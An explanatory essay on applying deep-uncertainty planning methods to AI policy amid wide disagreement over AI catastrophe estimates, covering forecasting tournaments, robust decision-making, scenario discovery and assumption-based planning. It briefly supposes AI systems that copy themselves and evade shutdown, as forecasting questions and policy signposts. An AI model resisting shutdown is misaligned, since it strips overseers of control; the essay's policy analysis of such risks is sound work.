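# Participatory decision-making under deep uncertainty for AI policy

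## The dispute over AI catastrophe estimates and the proposal to choose policies without them

Decision-making under deep uncertainty is a family of planning methods for people who have to choose a policy but cannot agree on what the future holds. One is robust decision-making, from the American research organisation RAND, in which analysts test policies against many possible futures and revise them where they fail. Another is exploratory modelling, in which analysts run a model many times under different assumptions to see what could happen. A third is assumption-based planning, in which planners list the assumptions a plan depends on and prepare for them to fail. Planners have tried such methods on problems including regional transport and climate policy.

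AI policy has the same difficulty in an extreme form. Governments are considering safeguards, which are policies to reduce harm from AI, such as required testing, incident reporting, licensing, or a pause in development. The case for the costlier safeguards often rests on a catastrophe estimate, which is a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe or human extinction by a given date. This estimate is nicknamed P(doom), and the term spread beyond specialists during 2026. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported that a September warning from the AI company Anthropic had prompted many public questions about P(doom). By October, Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, was calling the term "suddenly mainstream". He quoted the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Many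 informed people think that figure is far too high, and some think it is too low.

### How far apart the estimates are

The best-known attempt to measure the disagreement is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute: 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

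Medians don't show the spread within each group. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from almost zero to 1%. Even with each group's highest and lowest quarters excluded, the top of the experts' range is at least a hundred times the bottom of the superforecasters'.

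Although the organisers paid participants to persuade one another, four months of discussion in the tournament moved neither side materially, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They suspect that people looked for confirmation of their views when their forecasts could not be proved wrong until far in the future. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range.

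A follow-up study in April and May 2023 gave participants a better chance to persuade each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) brought together eleven "concerned" participants, all domain experts, and eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or left humanity with almost no economy, for a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun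 to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a 250-fold difference between estimates, based on the starting medians of 0.001 and 0.25. The final medians differ about 170-fold.

The participants also did not expect new evidence to settle the dispute soon. Rosenberg and colleagues had them look for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two camps' estimates closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the camps from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, averaged over both possible answers.

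Both camps thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90% for the median skeptic, 88% for the median concerned participant). They also gave similar odds, 30% and 40%, to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. They disagreed about how fast the world changes and how much weight to give a theoretical argument with many steps. An expert panel's estimate of AI catastrophe risk therefore partly reflects its members' views on those two more general questions.

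Publicly circulated estimates vary even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from named individuals, ranging from under 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The list draws on Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI, and the people on it were not all answering the same question, so it shows little more than the range of public claims.

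The newest panel figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, published as *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For the same death toll and date, AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% and superforecasters 2.13%, according to Hadshar's summary. The lower expert figures in 2026 don't establish that experts have become less worried, because the panels had different members and the newer forecasts each assume a particular pace of progress. The published highlights give no superforecaster median for this question, so readers can't tell from them whether the gap between experts and superforecasters has narrowed.

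The 2026 survey also asked how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability at 70%, the median expert at 62%, and the general public at 35%. Superforecasters have also come to expect faster progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed by 2028 at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. The two groups were far apart on extinction in 2022, but they now look close on serious but survivable harm. Safeguards against that kind of harm may not need a special method for handling disagreement, but disagreement remains a problem for safeguards justified by the worst case.

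### Why the disagreement stalls a citizen panel

A citizen panel is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Such a panel might have to decide whether to recommend a licensing scheme for the largest AI developers. In an example with invented numbers, the scheme costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the probability of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 units, so its expected benefit is 100 times that probability. At the concerned group's estimate of 20%, the benefit is 20 units and rejecting the scheme would be reckless. At the skeptics' estimate of 0.12%, the benefit is 0.12 units and the scheme would be a waste of money. The two sides can agree on every other number and still reach opposite recommendations, so the panel cannot judge the scheme until it has decided which experts to believe.

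Averaging the two estimates is of limited help, because the panel would then have to debate which average to use. The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, a natural choice for numbers that differ by orders of magnitude, is about 1.5%. A scheme that is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 5% would be justified under the arithmetic mean but not the geometric mean.

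Rosenberg and colleagues quote a skeptic who argued that a 1% chance that most of humanity dies should produce the same policy as a 25% chance, since both are "too damn high". This must be right for some safeguards. If the catastrophe in the example causes a loss of 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the scheme is worth adopting even at a probability of 0.12%. But the argument holds only when a safeguard's burden is small compared with the loss it might prevent, and the long pause in AI development that some people want would be a large burden. The argument also requires the panel to agree on how bad the loss would be, including how to count people not yet born.

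In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains the decision to join the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute. Gowers was not an expert and did not share the founder's level of alarm, but did not know how alarmed to be, given how many very intelligent people were. Gowers also writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected saving would be over eight million lives. This is correct for a cut of 0.1 percentage points. Although the argument seems not to need an estimate of the total risk, its plausibility depends on one. For the median skeptic, who puts the risk at 0.12%, mathematicians would have to remove five-sixths of it, which is much harder to believe.

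Panel members would be new to the subject, and there is a little evidence on how newcomers react to it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares, who runs a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, gave a short talk. Kestin then raised counterarguments in a longer conversation with him, and the audience asked questions. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, 15 knew only a little about the topic beforehand. Nine of those 15 raised their estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. They also became more confident. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The two groups had started with similar estimates.

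This study was small, and its participants had chosen to attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, given by a co-author of the book with that title. There was no matching talk by a skeptic, so the study cannot show that newcomers adopt the view of whichever speaker they hear. The result still contrasts uncomfortably with the tournament, where months of argument barely shifted people who already had a view. If a panel's estimate can rise that far in an hour, the choice and order of witnesses may settle its recommendation on licensing before members discuss the policy.

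Some critics would change what the panel asks for. Narayanan and Kapoor consider probabilities of AI catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy at all, while Lohn would have experts separately report the strength of the evidence for and against one. A proposal from the planning literature would instead change the order of the discussion.

### Deep uncertainty and the reversed order of analysis

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* gives three conditions, any one of which is enough. Deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on:

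1. which models describe how the main forces in a system relate to each other;
2. which probabilities to assign to the key variables;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

The dispute over worst-case outcomes from AI meets all three conditions. It meets the first because the concerned and skeptical groups disagreed about how the system works, including how readily AI systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction and how well society would respond. The examples above already illustrate the second. It meets the third because a rule against openly releasing powerful models would take something from the companies and researchers who build on them in order to protect everyone from a speculative harm, and no forecast, however good, can settle whether that trade is fair.

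Robert Lempert, a RAND researcher who has long promoted these methods, calls the ordinary approach "predict then act". As he describes it in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (Lempert 2021), analysts first ask what future conditions will be, then look for the best decision under those conditions, and finally check how sensitive the decision is to them. This is sensible when the first question has one answer, but when it has several, each party brings an analysis built on its own forecast. Lempert warns that these competing analyses can contribute to gridlock. He also argues that disagreements over values often turn into disagreements over facts, and gives public opinion on climate science as an example. This is a danger for a panel too, because a citizen who dislikes regulation has a reason to find the low estimate convincing, and one who distrusts technology companies has a reason to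 prefer the high one.

The alternative is to "agree on decisions", an approach Lempert takes from a 2014 World Bank working paper by Kalra, Hallegatte, Lempert and colleagues, *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*. The parties start with a proposed policy, identify the conditions under which it would do badly, and look for a version that does better under those conditions. They do not need probabilities to begin, and they do not have to end up with the same view of the future, so long as each can accept the policy for its own reasons. For example, a skeptic and a concerned expert who disagree about P(doom) might both accept a rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The skeptic might accept it because power failures and cyberattacks are likely enough to justify it regardless of any extinction risk, and the expert because small incidents could give warning of large ones.

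RAND holds that prediction-first methods exclude voices and foster public distrust, and that this approach can restore trust in science. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, similarly expects it to repair the conversation between experts, decision-makers and the public. These are large hopes, and they come from people who develop the methods. A reporting rule is also a much easier case for the approach than a pause, because it costs less.

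### What participants compare, and who they are

In this literature, a future is one complete set of assumptions about how the world turns out. For AI, one future might be that systems match the best human researchers by 2030, that two countries lead, and that the first serious accident comes early and frightens governments into cooperating. Changing any of those assumptions produces a different future. Computers can run through thousands of futures, but people cannot, so participants usually consider scenarios, which are descriptions of single futures or groups of similar ones, without probabilities attached. A page headed "rapid progress, little cooperation" would be a scenario, but adding "15% likely" would make it a forecast and bring back the argument about probabilities that the exercise was meant to postpone.

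A robust policy does acceptably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. Required outside testing before release would be robust if it caught dangerous systems in the futures that have them and caused only a modest delay in the others. Both conditions would need to be checked. An indefinite pause might do far better than testing in the worst futures but far worse in mild ones. In that case it would not be robust, even if people who expect the worst strongly favoured it.

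The people who compare these policies are either stakeholders or ordinary citizens, and much of the writing on participation fails to distinguish them. Stakeholders take part because of an office, an interest or expertise, such as the head of safety at an AI company or an official who would have to enforce the licensing scheme. They arrive with positions, and often with the power to block or carry out what the group decides, so their agreement is valuable in itself. Citizens may be chosen by lot, as when forty residents are selected to advise a parliament on AI testing. They have no such power, and most have no position. Their recommendation carries weight because they resemble the public and have listened to the evidence. "Agree on decisions" suits stakeholders better because they already know what they could accept, while citizens have to work that out during the process from material that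 someone else has selected.

That selection is the part of the approach most open to doubt. Somebody has to decide which futures to consider, whether to include one in which AI kills everyone, what a safeguard would achieve in each future, and how bad a result the group will tolerate. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% may well refuse to let the extinction future count against a policy, while someone who puts it at 50% may refuse to consider any policy that fails in that future. Each would be relying on a catastrophe estimate without stating it. It is therefore unclear whether choosing safeguards that hold up across many futures lets people who disagree this much reach a decision they otherwise could not, or only moves their disagreement into the choice of futures and of what counts as good enough.

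## How robust decision-making tests policies against many futures

Robust decision-making grew out of an argument about computer models that nobody could check. In the early 1980s, RAND was investing heavily in combat simulations, hoping to guide decisions about weapons and strategy. In April 1982, Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands and a British task force sailed to retake them. Everyone knew which forces each side had, so RAND analysts who distrusted the simulations challenged their colleagues to predict how the war would go. The colleagues declined, saying that the models existed to give insight. The doubters questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody would vouch for.

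In 1993 Steven Bankes, a computer scientist at RAND, distinguished two ways of using models. Some models combine everything known about a system and, once checked against reality, can stand in for it, as engineers' models of bridges do. Where such checking is impossible, a model can still show what would follow from a given set of assumptions, and exploratory modelling uses it only for that. One run is of little use, but a thousand runs might show that a plan goes badly only when two particular assumptions hold together, which is useful to know even if none of the runs resembles the actual future. Bankes later argued in *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* that methods that require a settled model, settled values and settled probabilities are of limited use for such systems.

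Robert Lempert and Steven Popper met the same difficulty in policy work. By their account, in the early 1990s they were working separately at RAND on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. In both cases the system was changing, so its past behaviour was a poor guide. Bankes was meanwhile asking how imperfect models could help a country prepare for its next war instead of its last one. Robust decision-making combined these lines of work. It uses exploratory modelling to run models many times, then adds steps for choosing a policy from the results.

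### Agreeing on what to test, and running the tests

The steps alternate between discussion and computing. RAND calls this "deliberation with analysis" and credits the US National Research Council with recommending it. Participants first discuss what they want and what they could do. Analysts then work out the consequences, and participants revisit their goals and options in light of the results.

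Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) gave an early full-length demonstration of this method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, which examines an old dispute over economic growth and the environment that somewhat resembles the one about AI. Their Scientific American article, *Shaping the Future*, explains that economists often expected new technology and rising prices to take care of pollution and scarcity, while environmental scientists feared that by the time the damage was unmistakable it would be too late to prevent it.

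The first step in the cycle is to agree on what to test. Participants supply the goals, the policies they might adopt and the uncertainties that worry them. Analysts organise this material and add the relationships between its parts, usually as equations. RAND groups all of this under four headings: uncertainties outside the decision-makers' control, policies, relationships, and measures of success. A panel on AI might list the pace of technical progress as an uncertainty, licensing as a policy, and the number of people harmed as a measure. The relationships would be the hardest to specify, because someone has to state how licensing changes the number of people harmed.

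Participants do not have to agree on what a good outcome is. The 2003 study scored every policy on four measures, each representing a different set of values. Lempert (2014), in *Embedding Some Benefit-Cost Concepts into Decision Support Processes with Deep Uncertainty*, goes further and proposes that analysts start from a wide range of ethical and factual views and identify which combinations change the ranking of the options. If two people disagree about how much to value future generations, but every plausible answer ranks the same safeguard first, the panel can leave that disagreement unresolved.

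The book demonstrates the computing better than the participation. RAND experts stood in for the various stakeholders, and Lempert and colleagues state that the study had too little detail and stakeholder involvement to support actual policy recommendations. Workman (2021) later developed a five-stage version for climate policy, which also begins with participants defining goals, values, options and uncertainties, with modelling and policymaking continually informing each other.

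In the second step, analysts run each policy through hundreds or thousands of futures. Participants do little at this stage, but the ranges they accepted earlier, such as the range for economic growth, determine which futures the computer tries. The 2003 study used Wonderland, a deliberately simple simulation of the world's economy, population and environment with 41 uncertain quantities. For each future, the analysts recorded each policy's regret, the gap between its result and that of the best policy for that future.

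One policy, "Stay the Course", kept existing environmental rules. It did well in futures where pollution per unit of output fell faster than the economy grew. Where the economy grew faster, pollution became so bad that governments eventually had to abandon the policy and try to undo the damage. The two rates had been nearly equal during the twentieth century, so historical data were of little use in choosing between these cases. The other policy, "Crash Program", spent heavily on cleaner technology and tightened rules from the start. It removed the risk of catastrophe but could waste money and slow growth. Opponents of a long pause in AI development object to it on much the same grounds.

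Analysts use probabilities at this stage where nobody disputes them. In a presentation on whether to strengthen a port terminal against rising seas at its next upgrade, Lempert describes a sample of 500 cases that varied five deeply uncertain quantities but used ordinary probability distributions for the better-understood ones. Only a few cases favoured strengthening the terminal at the next upgrade. The method is therefore compatible with forecasting. A panel on AI could accept a well-supported forecast of the cost of inspections, for example, without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe.

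### Finding where a policy fails

The third step, called scenario discovery, summarises the thousand results so that a panel can use them. Planners have long written scenarios by hand for this purpose, but according to the lecture notes *Scenario discovery* (2025), people often see a small hand-picked set as arbitrary or biased. Scenario discovery instead uses a statistical search to find the few conditions that best describe the futures in which a policy fails. Participants decide what counts as failure by setting a pass mark, the lowest result they would accept, and analysts then run the search.

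In a hypothetical example, analysts test a licensing scheme for the largest AI developers in 1,000 simulated futures, and it falls below the pass mark in 200. They search the results for a pattern and find that the scheme tends to fail when AI progress is rapid and no other major country adopts similar rules. Both conditions hold in 150 of the 1,000 futures, and the scheme fails in 120 of those.

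Coverage is the share of all failures that fit the rule, here 120 out of 200, or 60%. Density is the share of runs fitting the rule in which the scheme fails, here 120 out of 150, or 80%. The rule misses 80 failures that happen for other reasons and includes 30 runs in which the scheme does well enough. It is still informative because the scheme fails in only about 9% of the runs that do not fit the rule.

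Raising one of these percentages usually lowers the other. In the same invented example, an analyst could drop a condition or add one:

| The licensing scheme tends to fail when | Runs that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no other major country adopts similar rules | 300 | 170 | 85% | 57% |
| no other major country adopts similar rules, and AI progress is rapid | 150 | 120 | 60% | 80% |
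| no other major country adopts similar rules, AI progress is rapid, and the regulator takes over a year to hire inspectors | 60 | 57 | 28.5% | 95% |

The algorithm analysts most often use, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all the runs. It tries cutting a thin slice, perhaps a tenth of the runs, from the top or bottom of each uncertain quantity's range, and keeps whichever cut most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs. It repeats this until further cuts would gain little. Each cut makes the description of the failures more exact but leaves more of them outside it.

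Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, objects that the search has three goals (coverage, density and a small number of conditions), but this algorithm pursues only density and leaves analysts to deal with the other two afterwards. In slides by Lempert (2020), the software reports many alternative rules that trade off the three goals differently, and its user chooses among them. In a citizen panel, that user would almost certainly be an analyst, and the choice could matter a good deal. For example, anyone shown only the bottom row of the table might conclude that hiring inspectors faster would fix the licensing scheme, although that row leaves out more than two-thirds of the failures.

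A short rule matters because participants have to argue about it. A panel can remember two conditions over a weekend and question a witness about each, and a member who doubts the rule can point to the part that seems wrong. The conditions are also easy to turn into a scenario, such as a one-page description of a country that regulates alone while AI advances rapidly. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for a free software package, shows what can happen without a limit on length. Starting from 882 runs, of which 89 were of interest, the algorithm found a rule with a density of 100%, but the rule had six conditions and covered only 45 of the 89 cases. A lay panel would struggle to discuss six conditions at once, and some of the later ones may reflect chance patterns in a small number of runs.

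More elaborate algorithms have not solved this problem. The usual rules treat each quantity separately, so they describe failures badly when those failures depend on a combination of quantities, such as how fast AI progresses relative to how fast regulators learn. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* compared two standard algorithms with a newer one that can handle combinations, using test problems with known answers, and the newer algorithm did no better. Rules about combinations are also harder to state in a sentence.

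If the licensing scheme fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, that does not mean it has a 20% chance of failing, because analysts choose futures to cover the range of what might happen and may include many that almost nobody expects. If they had drawn half as many futures in which progress was rapid and no other country followed, the scheme would have failed in 140 of 925 runs, or 15%, with no change in the scheme or the world. The coverage of the two-condition rule would have dropped from 60% to 43%, while its density would have stayed at 80%. A panel that hears "it failed in a fifth of the runs" will very likely take this as a forecast unless somebody explains why it isn't one.

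### Weighing the failures and revising the policy

In the fourth step, analysts display the trade-offs, and participants judge whether the failures are bad enough and likely enough to justify changing the policy. Participants set aside the question of probabilities at the start, and they now need to consider it only for the conditions that affect the choice.

A dispute about US terrorism insurance is a good example. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. Congress responded with a federal guarantee against very large losses, and in 2007 it was debating whether to renew the guarantee. One main question was whether the guarantee cost taxpayers money or saved it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND ran a model through thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities.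 Two of the 17 best separated the cases in which the guarantee saved money from those in which it did not: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much of the uninsured losses a future Congress would pay for anyway.

RAND plotted these two quantities against each other and found that the guarantee saved money over a large region of the chart. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had reached the opposite conclusion, but both had assumed that Congress would give uninsured owners nothing after a major attack. Under almost any other assumption about compensation, they would have found that the guarantee saved money. People who disagreed about terrorism could therefore set much of that disagreement aside and ask whether Congress would refuse to help uninsured owners.

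Congress renewed the guarantee. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, but this is RAND's assessment of its own work, and Congress might have renewed the guarantee anyway. RAND also measured the likelihood of an attack relative to estimates from a firm that supplies risk information to insurers. An AI panel would lack this advantage, because no estimate of the likelihood of AI catastrophe exists that both camps would accept as a reference point.

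Participants can use a chart of this kind without agreeing on which part of it applies. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) demonstrates the method with a comparison of carbon taxes and clean-technology subsidies from RAND's early work. The axes in that study were probabilities: the chance that market failures would slow the spread of clean technology, and the chance that climate change would do serious damage. Taxes alone did better when both were low, and combining taxes with subsidies did better over most of the rest of the chart. A person who gave serious damage a 40% chance and one who gave it 90% could both be in the region that favoured the combination. Wrongly choosing the combination also cost relatively little, and less than wrongly choosing taxes alone.

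The boundary between two such regions marks the break-even probability, at which two policies are equally good in expectation. Participants need only decide whether they think the actual probability is higher or lower. This helps a great deal when the break-even probability is far from all their estimates, but much less when it falls between the estimates of opposing camps, as it might for a costly AI safeguard. If scenario discovery found that lighter safeguards fail mainly when AI systems develop goals that lead to human extinction, the panel would again be arguing about the probability of catastrophe, though it would at least know which safeguards depended on the answer.

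The fifth step is to invent better options and test them too. Participants and analysts both contribute, because seeing how a policy fails often shows how to fix it. In the environmental study, "Stay the Course" failed by acting too little and "Crash Program" by spending too much, so the team designed a policy that would adjust itself. This "safety valve" set strict limits on pollution and relaxed them if the cost of meeting them exceeded an agreed level. Industry would meet the limits without reaching that level if clean technology turned out to be cheap, and would get more time if it turned out to be expensive.

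The safety valve did well on all four measures over a wide range of futures, but it failed when innovation was extremely expensive. Lempert and colleagues then asked their stand-in stakeholders to imagine surprises (sharp breaks with current trends) and added these to the simulation as further tests. In the end, the policy still did badly in a few futures. The researchers said that decision-makers who chose not to guard against those futures would be making a wager.

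The analysts in the carbon study had closely examined only a few of the model's thirty uncertain quantities, so they used a program to search the others for any future that would overturn their conclusion. The program ran for most of the time they were writing up the results and found none.

In principle, the cycle continues until the decision-makers settle on a policy they consider robust. Nobody has shown in general that they would reach the same policy from a different starting point. A panel that starts with licensing will repair the weaknesses it finds and may end up with an excellent licensing scheme, when it would have improved liability law instead if it had started there. Testing several quite different policies from the beginning makes the result depend less on the starting point, but takes more work for everyone.

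### Filling in a table when nobody trusts a simulation

This method requires a simulation, and the carbon study had one with a respectable basis. Its analysts took plausible ranges for the uncertain quantities from published economic research and kept only versions of the model that reproduced the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use. This left 1,611 futures, whose projected mid-century emissions still differed by up to a factor of ten.

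Analysts have no fifty-year record of AI catastrophe that they could use to filter out bad models. Some researchers have proposed simulating AI governance, but the concerned camp and the skeptics do not agree on any equation that connects a licensing scheme to the chance of losing control of an AI system. Exploratory modelling does not strictly require such agreement, since analysts could write a model for each camp and run both. But each model would mostly express its authors' beliefs as numbers, and a lay panel might trust the output more than it deserved.

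Smithson and Ben-Haim (2015), in *Reasoned Decision Making Without Math?*, argue that many planning problems are too uncertain and complicated for realistic mathematical models, but that people can still apply qualitative ideas from decision theory to them. They recommend keeping choices adaptable as a proxy for robustness when robustness can't be calculated. A panel can also keep the structure of robust decision-making but replace the simulation with a table of options against futures, and fill in each cell by judgement. Ram (2012) similarly combines scenarios with scores for how well each option meets several criteria.

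A sensible division of labour has experts judge what would happen in each cell and participants judge whether that is acceptable. The experts should fill in their cells separately, with a reason for each, before they compare answers, since otherwise the most confident person in the room may fill in the whole table. Here is a small invented example for two safeguards, with futures that combine the pace of AI progress with whether the leading countries cooperate:

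| Future | Companies must report serious incidents | Ban on openly releasing powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, cooperation | Acceptable: modest cost, useful data | Fails: researchers lose access and little danger goes away |
| Slow progress, no cooperation | Acceptable: modest cost, some useful data | Fails: users turn to foreign models |
| Rapid progress, cooperation | Acceptable: early accidents lead to joint action | Acceptable: the most dangerous models stay under control |
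| Rapid progress, no cooperation | Disputed: warnings may come too late | Fails: developers abroad release similar models |

Participants can do a rough version of scenario discovery by reading down the columns. The ban is acceptable only when progress is rapid and the leading countries cooperate, so its supporters should think about how to obtain that cooperation. Incident reporting is acceptable in three futures and disputed in the fourth, and that dispute deserves most of the discussion. A concerned expert might expect a dangerous system to cause a disaster without warning, while a skeptic might expect many minor accidents first. Whether warnings come first is part of the disagreement behind their catastrophe estimates, but it is a narrower question than P(doom), and witnesses can address it directly. If the experts still disagree, the panel can split the row into two futures, one with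 early warnings and one without.

A table takes far less work than a simulation, and ordinary people can follow every step, but it is bad at finding interactions between conditions. Six conditions that can each go two ways produce 64 possible futures, so testing two safeguards would require 128 judgements, or more than ten hours at five minutes each. In practice a group would look at a handful of futures and could easily miss the important one. When RAND tested a Californian water plan, high costs resulted only from a combination of three of the six conditions it examined. A group that changed one condition at a time would have passed the plan in every case.

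A table also lacks exact thresholds. With RAND's insurance model, analysts could identify $40 billion as the size of attack that mattered, but a table has only labels such as "large" or "rapid". Coverage and density also mean little, because they would be percentages of a list that somebody wrote by hand.

The loss of surprise may be more damaging. Lempert and colleagues observe that people are very good at neglecting inconvenient facts, while a computer follows a chain of assumptions to its end, however long. A simulation can therefore produce a result that none of its builders expected. Experts who fill in a table can enter only consequences they have thought of. A panel could partly make up for this by asking a few people to find futures in which the most popular safeguard fails. Simulations also cannot produce an event that their equations leave out, which is why the 2003 study had to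 ask people for surprises.

Anyone can also reproduce a program's results by running it with the same inputs, and a critic can change one assumption and see what difference it makes. When experts fill in a table instead, different experts could fill it in differently, and the panel would have no way of knowing. The panel can check for this by having two groups of experts work separately and publish both tables with their reasons. For AI, one group should probably be concerned experts and the other skeptics. Opposed groups would show the panel which cells depend on whom it asked, whereas two mixed groups might produce matching tables only because they had made similar compromises.

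## How assumption-based planning finds what a safeguard depends on

In assumption-based planning, planners take an existing plan and work out what would have to be true for it to succeed. They need neither a simulation nor a table of futures. RAND developed the method for the US Army, whose planners had been projecting current trends up to thirty years ahead. When the Soviet empire collapsed, trends became a poor guide even to the next few years. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe the method as mainly a tool for making existing plans more robust and adaptable. It therefore suits a panel that already has a licensing scheme to examine better than one still choosing between licensing and liability law.

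### Load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions

An assumption here is a statement about the future that a plan relies on. A large plan may have hundreds, most of them harmless, such as that people will still buy electrical products. Planners look for assumptions that are both load-bearing (the plan fails without them) and vulnerable (a plausible event could make them false within the plan's lifetime). Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* illustrates this with a restaurant dinner for two. The plan always depends on the guest being free, which is a vulnerable assumption for a first date but a fairly safe one for a spouse's birthday.

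The most dangerous assumptions are often ones that nobody wrote down. To find them, Dewar and colleagues look for the choices in a plan and ask what must be true for each to be right. They did this with the Army's draft doctrine for future battles and interviewed the people who drafted it. Together they settled on 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. One of the eight was that American long-range weapons would at least match any enemy's.

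To find vulnerable assumptions, the team asked 16 RAND analysts and Army officers to imagine waking after a thirty-year sleep. They had to say what the Army's job now was, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, such as whether the United Nations had acquired enough military force to enforce sanctions. The team learned from the questions which changes these experts thought possible, without anyone having to predict them. An AI policy panel could do the same by imagining having to review its licensing scheme in 2040.

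An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible change could make it fail, so two experts whose catastrophe estimates differ a hundredfold can still agree that an assumption might fail. If the list of vulnerable assumptions grows too long to handle, Dewar and colleagues recommend keeping those with the highest risk, roughly their importance multiplied by the probability that they fail. They also advise against shortening the list early, and point out that the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe once looked unlikely enough to leave out. Someone with a very low catastrophe estimate might similarly remove the assumption that people will always be able to shut an AI system down, and the method provides no way to tell whether that is a mistake.

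### Signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions

A signpost is an observable event or measure showing that an assumption is failing. Shaping actions protect an assumption, and hedging actions prepare for its failure. In the restaurant example, repairing an unreliable car before the dinner is a shaping action, while arranging in advance to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action.

Dewar and colleagues take a larger example from Peter Schwartz's book on strategic planning. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from a North Atlantic field, on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet share of their oil and gas markets to 35%, but if relations improved, cheap Soviet gas could push prices down. Shell's planners listed people who might lead a reforming Soviet government, including Mikhail Gorbachev,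 whose rise would be a signpost. Meanwhile, the company worked to cut the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half what they had cost six months earlier.

This is a success story chosen after the event, and better evidence is scarce. Dewar concedes that the surprises the method has prevented are hard to count. Dewar and colleagues judge the method by whether planners find it useful, which is a weak test because it might mainly make planners feel prepared.

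Planners also have to decide which actions can wait. They can delay an action if a signpost will appear early enough to complete it afterwards. If the signpost will come too late, or if the action is slow and has no clear signpost, they should consider starting now. Some assumptions lack an obvious signpost. For example, participants in an Army workshop considered a future in which the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's police force, and could not identify any single event that would clearly signal this change.

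An adaptive plan sets out in advance what people will do when a signpost appears. The environmental "safety valve" described earlier did this by relaxing pollution limits if costs passed an agreed level. For AI, a government might keep inspections light until independent testers found a model that could evade shutdown, then require developers to get permission before training a larger one. A skeptic who expects testers never to find such a model can accept the stricter rules because they will probably never apply. An expert who is worried about the risk can accept light inspections at first, knowing the rules will tighten if testers do find one. The bargain works only if people can recognise the signpost when it appears and then do what they agreed.

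### Voluntary promises to pause

Anthropic adopted a plan of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A government that relies on such promises assumes that companies will keep them despite competition. This assumption is load-bearing because, without a law, nothing else would make the company pause. It is also vulnerable, because a company that pauses may lose customers and staff to its rivals.

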